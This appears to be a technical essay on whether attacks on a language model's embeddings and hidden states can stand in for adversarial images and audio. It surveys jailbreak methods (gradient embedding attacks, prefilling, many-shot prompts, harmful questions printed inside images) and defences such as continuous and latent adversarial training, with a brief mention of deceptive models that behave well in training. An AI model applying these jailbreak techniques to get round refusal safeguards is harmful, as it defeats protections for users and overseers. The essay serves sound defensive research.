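# Embedding-space perturbations as a proxy for adversarial images and audio

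## How text, images and sound enter a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from everything before it. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they also accept photographs, video and recorded speech. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but that training can fail when someone computes a small change to a picture and sends the altered picture with the request. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial image, and a recording altered this way is called adversarial audio.

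Some proposed defences against adversarial images use no images in training. Their designers disturb the vectors (lists of numbers) on which a language model computes, train the model to keep refusing harmful requests under the disturbance, and expect the refusals to carry over to images and sound. Other researchers attack a model's vectors directly to estimate how it will fare against real images or recordings. Both uses treat a change to the vectors as a proxy for a change to the image or sound. How good the proxy is depends first of all on how text, images and sound enter the model.

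### One request and one photograph

Suppose a user types a request for help breaking into a company's network and attaches a photograph of the company's office router. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, but it is convenient for following both inputs. Liu, Li and colleagues built it in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) by connecting a pretrained image network (the encoder) to a pretrained language model, Vicuna, through a small network (the projector). Models built this way are called adapter-based models.

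Text enters the model through a table lookup. A tokenizer splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model has an embedding matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. Token number 512 always maps to row 512, regardless of the surrounding text. That row, a vector of *d* numbers, is the token's embedding, so a request of *M* tokens becomes *M* embeddings.

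The photograph has no vocabulary entry, so the model has to compute its embeddings. Neo, Ong and colleagues describe the steps in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). In LLaVA-1.5, software crops the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder, CLIP, divides the square into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches and outputs one feature vector per patch. CLIP's developers trained it alongside a text network so that a picture and its caption would receive similar vectors. The projector then maps each feature vector to a vector of *d* numbers, the same length as the language model's text embeddings. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single matrix multiplication, H = WZ, where Z is the features and H is the resulting embeddings. Liu and colleagues later replaced it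 with a two-layer network and got better results.

The model joins the two stacks into one sequence, X = [E_image; E_text], with 576 + *M* rows. The language model, which accounts for more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, processes this sequence as it would a long text and starts to generate an answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, a later open model, where the patch vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token".

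The image rows have the same format as word embeddings, but they do not correspond to words. Neo and colleagues report that the projected vectors have no meaning when mapped back to the vocabulary, even though the first stage of LLaVA's training aligns image features with the word-embedding space. The patches that show the router should therefore not be expected to land near the embedding of "router". Neo and colleagues call such vectors soft prompts, which are inputs that steer a language model although no text produces them.

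The vectors carry specific content, though. In one experiment on LLaVA-1.5, the researchers replaced the embeddings covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576, with an average image embedding. The model then left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had correctly included it. Replacing a similar number of randomly chosen embeddings did much less damage. They also found that the vectors at the image positions move closer to recognisable words as they pass through the layers, even though nobody trained the model to do this. A language model can evidently work with input vectors that are far from any word's embedding.

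Some adapter-based models feed image features into the language model's layers as well as its input. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL keeps the usual encoder, projector and language model, and compresses each two-by-two block of features into one embedding. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states (the vectors that each layer passes to the next) of the first three language-model layers. An adversarial image therefore perturbs this model in four places, and a defence that covers only the input embeddings misses three of them.

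Sound enters in much the same way. In the speech model described in *Voxtral* (2025), software turns the waveform into a spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time), an encoder turns the spectrogram into feature vectors, and an adapter shortens the series of vectors before the language model receives it. A current model, described in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), uses about one general-audio embedding per 160 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech add about 62 embeddings to the sequence that text, images and sound share. The much smaller model in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) reserves a run of placeholder positions in its input and overwrites the embeddings there with the projected audio or image vectors.

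An ordinary chat model would decline to help with the break-in because of refusal training. Developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then adjust it towards the responses that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that these techniques do not specifically account for inputs optimised to defeat them. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's hidden states during training, is meant to address this gap.

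### Small steps

An attacker who edits the text of a request can only swap whole tokens, because no valid text input lies between one token and another. Each position holds one entry from the vocabulary, which has about 250,000 entries in Qwen3.8-Omni, so a 20-token message is one of roughly 10^108 possibilities.

This matters because the most efficient attacks on neural networks use gradients. A gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which some measure of the output changes when that number changes slightly. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient for a text's embeddings. But moving an embedding along the gradient produces a vector that matches no row of the embedding matrix, and replacing that vector with the nearest real token's embedding can undo what the step gained.

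Unlike text, an image can be changed in very small steps. A colour value usually takes one of 256 levels, and neighbouring levels look almost identical. A 336 by 336 colour image has 338,688 such values, and an attacker can adjust them all at once. Each stage between the pixels and the model's first word is a smooth computation, so gradients pass back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to every pixel. Audio offers similar freedom. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, the rate that Qwen3.8-Omni uses, contain 160,000 adjustable numbers.

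In 2023, Carlini and colleagues compared text and image attacks meant to make chat models produce specified toxic phrases. Two text attacks, with up to 30 tokens under the attacker's control, succeeded against Vicuna at most 8% of the time. Image attacks succeeded every time on LLaVA and on all three configurations of two other multimodal models. The researchers used the same crude check for both kinds of attack, searching the output for the toxic words.

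The low figure for text is weak evidence that refusal training works and that only images are a problem, because the text attacks missed solutions that existed. The same researchers showed this with puzzles for GPT-2, an older model, in which they already knew from brute-force search that some text would produce the target output. The better of the two text attacks solved 11% of these puzzles, and 31% when it could alter ten times as many tokens. Stronger attacks soon followed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) credits Zou and colleagues with an efficient text attack published later that year, and *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) cites success rates for it of 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2. The discreteness of text means that attacks take more time and computation, but it doesn't prevent them.

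Some models turn images into discrete tokens too. According to *MoMa* (2024), Chameleon represents a 512 by 512 image as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, which share a vocabulary with the text tokens. The attacker still controls the pixels before the model rounds them to codebook entries, and the experiments in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) use an approximate gradient for the rounding step. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that takes both continuous audio embeddings and discrete audio tokens.

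### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input *x* so that the model produces an output it otherwise would not. An example is a faint pattern of noise over the router photograph that turns a refusal into an answer. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the version with a chosen target as an optimisation problem:

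minimise L(F(*x* + δ), *y*) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here F is the model, *y* is the output that the attacker wants, and the loss L measures how far the model's output is from *y*. The constraint limits the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. If an attacker shifts four colour values by three levels each, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 6 and an L-infinity norm of 3.

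The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, for example, lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The number means little without its norm, because the same perturbation can have very different sizes in different norms. If an attacker changes every value of a 336 by 336 image by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 18, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

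Perturbation budgets come from research on image classifiers, where the usual aim was a change too faint for a person to see. That aim suits an attacker who plants an image for someone else's assistant to open. A user trying to get around a chatbot's refusals doesn't need to hide the noise, so Carlini and colleagues let their image attack make changes of any size and reported how much change it needed. The mean L2 distortion was 0.86 on LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 on the other models.

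Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for searching within a budget. It takes a step along the gradient, moves the perturbation back inside the budget if the step took it outside, and repeats. If the budget is 8 levels and a step leaves a pixel changed by 10, PGD cuts the change back to 8.

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights. Anyone who downloads LLaVA has this access, but a customer who sends photographs to a commercial chat service has to query the model repeatedly or reuse an attack developed on another model. The survey by Jain and colleagues lists 65 studies of attacks on multimodal models. Of these, 16 assume white-box access and 36 assume black-box access, where the attacker sees only the model's output. Images or video appear in 58 of the studies and audio in only 9, so claims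 about audio generally rest on less evidence.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers, so 40 answers to 100 requests give an ASR of 40%. The rate can change considerably depending on what counts as an answer. A common shortcut is to search the output for refusal phrases and score everything without one as a success. Schwinn and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, note that this counts gibberish as harmful and misses harmful answers that contain an apology. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In the same paper, one set of attacks on Llama 2 scored 68.5% on a single response per request, and 100% when a harmful response at any point during the attack counted.

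### Attacking the embeddings themselves

In an embedding-space attack, an attacker with access to the model's weights leaves them unchanged and optimises the input embeddings directly. No real text, image or sound has to be able to produce those embeddings. In the break-in example, the attacker would keep the words of the request and add a few freely adjustable vectors after them. The versions that Schwinn and colleagues studied in both papers also set no limit on the size of the perturbation, because the aim was to find a model's worst behaviour.

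The attack is fast. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues reported that it made Llama 2 begin a compliant answer to every request in a standard harmful set, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. They said text attacks at the time needed several orders of magnitude more passes. One set of vectors can also work for many requests. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers optimised a single perturbation on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on close to 100% of those, again under the generous rule that counts a success at any point during the attack.

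Only someone with the model's weights can mount such an attack, because the attacker needs gradients to find the vectors and control over the model's internal input to insert them. A commercial service that accepts text gives customers neither the gradients nor that control. The vectors also don't work unmodified on a different model, since each model has its own embedding space. In practice the threat concerns open-weight models, where attackers have other options, such as fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. Schwinn and colleagues found that on Llama 2 the embedding attack took less compute than fine-tuning and was at least as successful.

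When a service accepts photographs, each picture a customer uploads adds hundreds of computed vectors to the sequence, and the customer can change those vectors by changing the pixels. The customer still cannot insert arbitrary vectors, only ones that the encoder and projector can produce from some image.

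## The argument that embedding attacks stand in for images and audio

A customer who uploads a photograph therefore has only some of the options open to an attacker who holds the weights. One possible defence is to train the model to refuse whatever vectors the attacker with the weights inserts, which should also block any attack the customer could make with a photograph.

### The containment argument

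Take the break-in request and keep its wording fixed. Let X be the set of images that the attacker may submit, for instance every picture within some budget of the router photograph. Let g be the encoder and projector together, so that g(x) is the stack of vectors that image x produces. The reachable set g(X) holds every stack that some image in X can produce. Let h be the language model, which takes a stack along with the request and writes an answer. The argument then runs:

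1. The language model receives an image only as vectors, so x affects the answer only through g(x).
2. An embedding attacker may choose any stack of vectors in some set B.
3. B contains everything that a permitted image can produce: g(X) ⊆ B.
4. The model refuses throughout B: h(e) is a refusal for every e in B.
5. Therefore h(g(x)) is a refusal for every x in X.

For any image x in X, the vectors g(x) lie in g(X) and therefore in B. The model refuses everywhere in B, so it refuses x. The proof doesn't depend on how g works, so it also covers speech, with an audio encoder and adapter as g. In a model like Qwen3-VL, which also adds image features to the first three layers, g has to include those features and B has to cover them.

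The argument is valid, and it is attractive because optimising vectors is faster than optimising images. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeMLLM, a defence that trains multimodal models against freely adjustable vectors placed around a harmful request. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, a round of training took about 21 seconds with eight such vectors in front of the request, and 84 seconds when the researchers optimised an image there instead.

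### Where practice departs from the argument

Defenders usually train on a B that does not contain g(X), and continuous adversarial training (CAT) is the clearest case. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let the attacker move each token embedding of a harmful prompt a short distance, from E(vᵢ) to E(vᵢ) + δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is between 0.05 and 0.1 of the average size of a token embedding. A 20-token prompt therefore remains 20 vectors, each close to the embedding of a real token. In LLaVA-1.5, a photograph adds 576 more vectors, which don't resemble the embeddings of any words, so this B contains no images, adversarial or ordinary.

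SafeMLLM comes closer because its attacker adds new vectors, eight before the request and eight after it. Yin and colleagues use the first eight to "act as the adversarial image", since the multimodal models they consider put the image before the text. Eight is still far fewer than the 576 embeddings LLaVA uses for an image. There is some evidence from text that training on short attacks protects against longer ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Fu and colleagues that training on adversarial suffixes of one length defends against suffixes of quadratically greater length. If the protected length were simply the square of the training length, and this held for images too, training with eight vectors would protect against attacks using 64. The 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 uses 64 embeddings for an image, but LLaVA uses nine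 times as many.

Making B larger makes containment easier to secure but refusal throughout B harder. An attacker with 576 vectors of unlimited size could reproduce any image's embeddings in LLaVA-1.5, so containment would hold automatically. But the model would then have to refuse throughout an enormous set, and in their 2024 experiments Schwinn and colleagues broke refusals on nearly every request with only a handful of vectors of unlimited size. It also isn't clear that a developer should want refusal everywhere in such a set. It includes the embeddings of every ordinary text of that length, such as an instruction to explain why the request that follows is illegal, which a good assistant would carry out. In their own training runs, Xhonneux and colleagues found that enlarging B by raising ε made models more robust but less useful.

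Even for a small B, training a model to resist the attacks that the trainer tried does not guarantee that it will refuse everywhere in B. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) defines the training problem in terms of the worst perturbation, δ*. In practice, the trainer approximates δ* with a short gradient search (ten steps in Xhonneux and colleagues' work) and updates the weights against whatever the search found, so the model may still comply at a point that the search missed.

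Adversarial training also samples only some requests, and the resulting models can fail on other phrasings without any optimised perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained models, including their own, tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, as in the training data, and to answer requests phrased politely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained Llama 3 against perturbations of both embeddings and hidden states. They found it relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but a question presented as curiosity about a history lesson still worked.

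The remaining departure concerns the text that accompanies the image. CAT, SafeMLLM and the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues all train refusal only on harmful text requests, because a model that refused throughout B whatever the user typed would also refuse to describe a holiday photograph. To keep the model useful, each method also trains on harmless requests. The argument can therefore support only the claim that no image will make the model comply with a harmful request that the user has typed out.

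An image attack doesn't have to include such a request. The FigStep paper describes an attack that prints the harmful question on a plain white image and pairs it with a harmless sentence asking the model to answer the question shown. In the break-in example, the user would put the request in the picture and type nothing objectionable. The picture's vectors might well lie inside B, but the model never learned to refuse them beside a harmless sentence. Enlarging B doesn't fix this, because the model has to refuse some stacks and answer others, such as those from a photographed homework question, when the harmless sentence is the same. Refusal throughout B is therefore no longer the right goal.

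Text attacks offer a precedent. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues examined a defence that checked every substring of a prompt for a harmful instruction. They replaced the harmful words with vague ones, so that the prompt asked for a script to "do things" in a piece of software, and optimised a string of gibberish to supply the rest. The checker flagged neither part, and the model started to give the harmful answer. But the model became difficult to attack when they removed the instruction altogether, so an attacker may still need some instruction, even if it doesn't look harmful.

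### Harmful embeddings that no image produces

The converse does not hold, because a model can refuse every permitted image and still comply for some embedding in B. For example, suppose an image were a single brightness value between 0 and 1, g mapped it to a value between 0.2 and 0.3, and B ran from 0 to 1. If the model complied only for embeddings above 0.9, an embedding attack would succeed even though the model would refuse every image.

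Real embedding attacks may well find points of this sort, since nothing in the optimisation restricts the vectors to those an image could produce. Such points exist deeper in the network too. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that the mapping from one layer to the next is not typically surjective (it doesn't reach every possible output), so real inputs cannot produce every hidden state.

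Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage for a defender, who cannot hope to find every failure by searching a model's inputs. A search over hidden states may expose a weakness without the defender having to find the input that triggers it. Before their experiments, Jermyn (2022) had discussed the idea in *Latent Adversarial Training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. His concern was deceptive models, which might behave well in training because they recognise it as training. An ordinary adversarial search would need an input that fools such a model into thinking it has been deployed. *Latent Adversarial Training* describes the method as a kind of relaxed adversarial training, in which more general evidence that the model is capable of bad behaviour may be enough.

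For someone who wants to forecast image attacks, the extra points are a nuisance. Let S(e) be a score for how strongly the model favours the harmful answer when it receives the stack e. If B contains g(X), then

max over x in X of S(g(x)) ≤ max over e in B of S(e).

The success rate of the best possible embedding attack is therefore an upper bound on that of the best possible image attack. A low bound would be reassuring, provided that the search was thorough enough to find the true maximum, but a high one is little help in forecasting how often image attacks will succeed. Schwinn and colleagues broke Llama 2 on every request, for example, and image attacks on a Llama-based model could still succeed always, rarely or never.

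### A guarantee, or better odds

The same argument is often used for two different claims. The strong claim is that robustness to embedding perturbations guarantees robustness to images, which requires every premise, including containment and refusal throughout B. The weak claim is that training on embedding perturbations makes a model more likely to resist adversarial images. This can be true even if B contains no image, as long as the resistance extends beyond the vectors used in training, which has to be tested experimentally.

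None of these researchers asserts the strong claim. Schwinn and colleagues come closest to linking the two kinds of attack in their 2023 paper, where they write that image and audio inputs expose a model to vulnerabilities "inherent to continuous space models". They claim that both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness, but they don't infer that the same defence would work against both. In 2024 they doubted that anyone could make language models robust to such attacks without a considerable breakthrough.

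Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether robustness to embedding perturbations carries over to attacks written in text, and concluded that it does. They make no claim about images, but their result gives some support to the weak claim. One of the attacks they tested appends a string of tokens to the prompt, which takes the input outside the small balls around the original tokens, so the resistance must have spread beyond B. It did not spread evenly, since an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt still had a high success rate on two of the five models.

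They also compared variants of one model and found that loss under the embedding attack correlated with loss under the appended-string attack at r = 0.99. They therefore suggest using embedding attacks to evaluate robustness with little compute, which is the forecasting use of the proxy. The correlation rests on very little data, because their reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation of that size with four data points.

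Casper and colleagues, and later Sheshadri and colleagues, make the weak claim in its most general form. Casper and colleagues perturb hidden states in the hope of protecting against failures that nobody has foreseen, and say they are not trying to stop an attacker who can reach those states. They list images among the forms that jailbreaks can take. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise conclude that the training can help even when a developer doesn't know precisely what the failure is, though their evidence comes from text jailbreaks, backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training) and the removal of unwanted knowledge.

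Casper and colleagues ran one experiment with images, on a classifier with no language model. They perturbed a late layer during training, then tested the classifier on 18 held-out kinds of image attack. Across the whole trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy, this method produced a 68% greater improvement than perturbing pixels. The result is encouraging for the weak claim, but the hidden states came from real images throughout, whereas CAT starts from word embeddings.

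In the same paper, most of the classifiers trained on pixel perturbations became more vulnerable to the held-out attacks. Hidden-state training also made a language model more responsive to a planted trigger in some configurations. Robustness training can therefore make a model more vulnerable to an attack it did not cover, so a defender who relies on the weak claim has to test that claim on the attack in question.

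Yin and colleagues explicitly apply the idea to images. They write that vectors before and after the request can "unify" adversarial perturbations from different modalities, and they test the trained models on real adversarial images. They claim that the defense is effective, though the defended 7-billion-parameter LLaVA still gave harmful answers to 6% of requests under one image attack. They also caution that SafeMLLM may not work against audio or video. The containment argument applies equally to images and sound, so they would have no reason for this caution if they were offering a guarantee.

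## Training against perturbed embeddings and hidden states

Whether robustness extends beyond the perturbations used in training depends on where those perturbations are applied, how large they may be, what output the attack targets, and which loss the trainer minimises in response. The containment argument does not settle these choices.

### One training step

Adversarial training pairs two optimisations. For a model F with weights θ, inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ, Casper and colleagues write the standard objective as

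min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The inner maximisation searches for the permitted perturbation δ that most increases the loss on each example. The outer minimisation changes the weights so that the model gives the right output despite δ. Training alternates between taking a few gradient steps on δ with the weights fixed and updating the weights with δ fixed.

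CAT adapts this scheme to chat models. For the break-in request, one step would go like this:

1. The software draws the request x from a set of harmful requests, along with a harmful answer ŷ ("Sure, here is how to get into the network") and a safe answer y. Xhonneux and colleagues used the same safe answer for every request, "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. It looks up the embeddings of the request and adds a perturbation δ. Ten times over, it moves δ in the direction that makes ŷ more likely, keeping each token's perturbation within the budget.
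3. With δ in place, it computes how far the model is from giving the safe answer and how close it is to giving the harmful one.
4. It also computes the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, with no perturbation, and updates the weights on the combined total.

Without the harmless conversations, a model could do perfectly by apologising to everyone. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven harmless examples for each harmful one. If v is a harmless prompt and u a good answer to it, the total loss is

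0.5 · [−log P(y | x + δ)] + 0.5 · log P(ŷ | x + δ) − log P(u | v).

The three parts are the toward loss, the away loss and the utility loss. The away loss needs a limit because log P(ŷ) falls without bound as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In early experiments, the away loss came to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers therefore clamped it, at −5 for most models, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%.

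This differs slightly from the min-max problem above because the attack in step 2 makes the harmful answer more likely, whereas the worst perturbation for the toward loss would make the safe answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a separate attack for each part, but left it for future work because of the extra computation.

### Continuous adversarial training against text attacks

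CAT measures its budget in the L2 norm, as a fraction of the average embedding size. The budget was 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For the two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3, the paper's text gives 0.1, but its table of CAT settings gives 0.3.

The researchers then attacked the models with real text. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a string to the request, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table gives attack success rates before and after CAT, as scored by an automated classifier.

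| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B) | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral (7B) | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Each figure comes from 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points and small differences mean little. However, the drop under GCG is large on every model. PAIR is the exception. Its prompts are fluent text that puts the request in a new setting, which may have little in common with a small perturbation of the original words' representations.

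The paper also has a variant, CAPO, that needs no harmless data. It measures how much more likely each answer has become by taking the log-ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The perturbation is applied only to the model in training. The loss pulls the safe answer's log-ratio towards a fixed lead of 1/(2β) over the harmful answer's, which is 2 when β is 0.25. Because the target is a fixed lead and not the largest possible one, the model is less likely to drift into refusing everything.

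On Phi-3, CAPO cut the success rate of all three attacks to 0%, including PAIR, which CAT had left at 40%. CAPO also did less damage to ordinary use than CAT. The researchers wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". Phi-3 answered 97.5% of them before training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO. Both methods perturb the same embeddings, so where the perturbation enters cannot explain the difference, but the two runs also differed in loss, budget and length of training.

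Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the extra fine-tuning alone could explain the gains by training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack. GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 62.5 points when training used one attack step per example and 52.5 with the usual ten. In this case, nearly all of the resistance to text attacks came from the embedding perturbations, which is the kind of transfer that the weak claim requires.

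Even in embedding space, the trained Gemma and Phi-3 models resist only perturbations of limited size. When the researchers removed the size limit, the loss went to zero and the models began to comply with every request. They ran this attack to check whether training had merely hidden the gradients, and it had not. The result also means that CAT does not produce refusal throughout any B large enough to contain arbitrary image embeddings.

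R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on token strings found by GCG instead of perturbed embeddings. One weight update on Mistral took 1,568 seconds with R2D2, compared with 3.2 seconds with CAT.

### Perturbing a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper. Casper and colleagues split the network in two, with f for the layers before the perturbation and g for the layers after it. The objective becomes

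min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Their version uses an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the correct output rather than steering the model toward a particular bad one. The training data can therefore be ordinary, with no examples of harmful requests or answers.

Real inputs cannot produce every hidden state, so the search for adversarial perturbations may reach states that no real input can produce. Casper and colleagues limit this by clipping the perturbed values to the smallest and largest values in the unperturbed batch. The clipping is crude because a vector can have every entry within that range and still not correspond to any input.

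They chose which layer to perturb by trial and error. Layer 3 worked best in a 24-layer text classifier, and in the 32-layer Llama 2 they perturbed layer 4. They ran each experiment with several perturbation budgets, and they concede that the size of a hidden-state perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. They also tried a budget that allowed larger changes to neurons whose values normally vary more, and found no clear difference.

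#### The image-classifier experiment

The image experiment used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard dataset. Casper and colleagues first planted eight backdoors in the network, each of which made it give a randomly chosen wrong label when a trigger was present. Four of the triggers were 64 by 64 pixel patches pasted into the photograph, and four were natural features that some photographs already contained.

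They then fine-tuned the network for one pass through clean ImageNet data. One group of runs used adversarial perturbations of the pixels. Another used adversarial perturbations of the hidden activations that leave the last residual block, just before the network averages them into a single vector. A control group used random perturbations at the same hidden layer. They repeated each type of run with different budgets and saved the network at several points during training.

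The researchers tested the saved networks on clean test images, images carrying the backdoor triggers, and images altered by 18 of the 20 attacks in a suite by Kaufmann and colleagues. They left out two that bound pixel changes in an Lp norm because these were too similar to the attacks used in pixel training.

More robust networks tend to do worse on clean images, so the researchers plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy for each method and measured the area under the frontier of best trade-offs. Networks trained on hidden-state perturbations made up the whole frontier in every comparison. Their improvement in area was 68% greater than with pixel training for both the patch backdoors and the held-out attacks, but only 1.5% greater for the natural-feature backdoors. Some pixel-trained networks became more robust to the held-out attacks, as Kaufmann and colleagues had found, but most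 became more vulnerable.

The result is less informative about a language model that receives images from a separate encoder. In ResNet-50, only the averaging step and the final classification layer come after the perturbation. Training adjusts all the weights, including those of the vision layers before the perturbation, so those layers can learn to produce features that can still be classified correctly when perturbed.

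A defender who trains only the language model and freezes the encoder cannot make the encoder less sensitive to small changes in an image. If a small change to the router photograph causes a large change in CLIP's features, the language model can only learn to respond differently to the changed features.

#### Results on text

The advantage over shallower perturbations was much smaller for text. The classifier had to recognise passages that describe someone being injured, and the test set included misleading passages written by people. Perturbing layer 3 improved the area under the frontier by 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings did on the misleading passages, and by 1.0% more on planted backdoors.

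The experiments on Llama 2 gave mixed results. Casper and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then trained it on desirable text alone under perturbation, and measured how thoroughly it forgot the undesirable text. On one dataset, hidden-state perturbations were better than embedding perturbations at removing undesirable text but worse at removing backdoors. On another dataset, they were better at removing backdoors, and neither method was clearly better at removing undesirable text. The paper did not test jailbreaks.

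### Giving the hidden-state attack a target

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attack a specific harmful answer to aim for, as CAT does, and kept the perturbation in the hidden states. For a request x with harmful answer r and refusal c, the attack minimises

−log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ)),

which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then minimises the same expression with r and c exchanged. Unlike in CAT, the attack and the defence therefore pull on the same two probabilities in opposite directions.

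The away term used by Sheshadri and colleagues also behaves differently from CAT's. Once training has reduced the probability P of the harmful answer to 1%, the term −log(1 − P) is about 0.01 and can hardly fall further, so it needs no clamp. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried this form in CAT and reported that they could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues did get usable models with it, so whether this form works seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

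The perturbations enter at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They are optimised together, but each has its own L2 budget. The researchers chose four roughly evenly spaced layers after finding that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and they set the budgets with a sweep. They perturbed only the request's positions, not the answer's, because the attack and the model train on different answers.

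To keep the model useful, they either trained it on harmless conversations or penalised changes in its predictions on those conversations. The penalty was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. The penalty generally worked better than training on the conversations, and they used it for Llama 3.

| | CAT | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
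|---|---|---|---|
| Where the perturbation enters | Embeddings of the request | One hidden layer | Four hidden layers, at the request's positions |
| Norm and budget | L2 per token, 0.05 to 0.3 of the average embedding size | Lp norm, several budgets per experiment | L2 per layer, chosen by a sweep |
| Aim of the attack | A given harmful answer | Any rise in the loss on the correct output | A given harmful answer instead of the refusal |
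| Harmful examples needed | Yes | No | Yes |

The version that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on jailbreaks combines refusal training, CAT-style perturbations of the embeddings, and targeted LAT. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, an automated judge gave these attack success rates:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
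| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based text attack. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying.

Refusal training without perturbation accounts for most of the improvement under four of the five attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma, where fine-tuning without an attack barely helped. The two groups used different models, losses and data, so it is hard to say which result is typical. The perturbations made the clearest difference under PAIR, where refusal training alone left the model slightly more vulnerable. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden-state perturbations, because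 the final column also includes embedding perturbations.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. Under a different automated judge, PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 was 54% instead of 8.9%, and GCG's was 59.6% instead of 19.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. The training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only modestly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

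They also repeated the training with an untargeted hidden-state attack, optimized only to stop the model from refusing. This did less harm to general performance than the targeted version. Robustness was similar or slightly worse in most cases, but much worse under prefilling and GCG. A targeted attack seems worth using when the defender knows what the model should never say.

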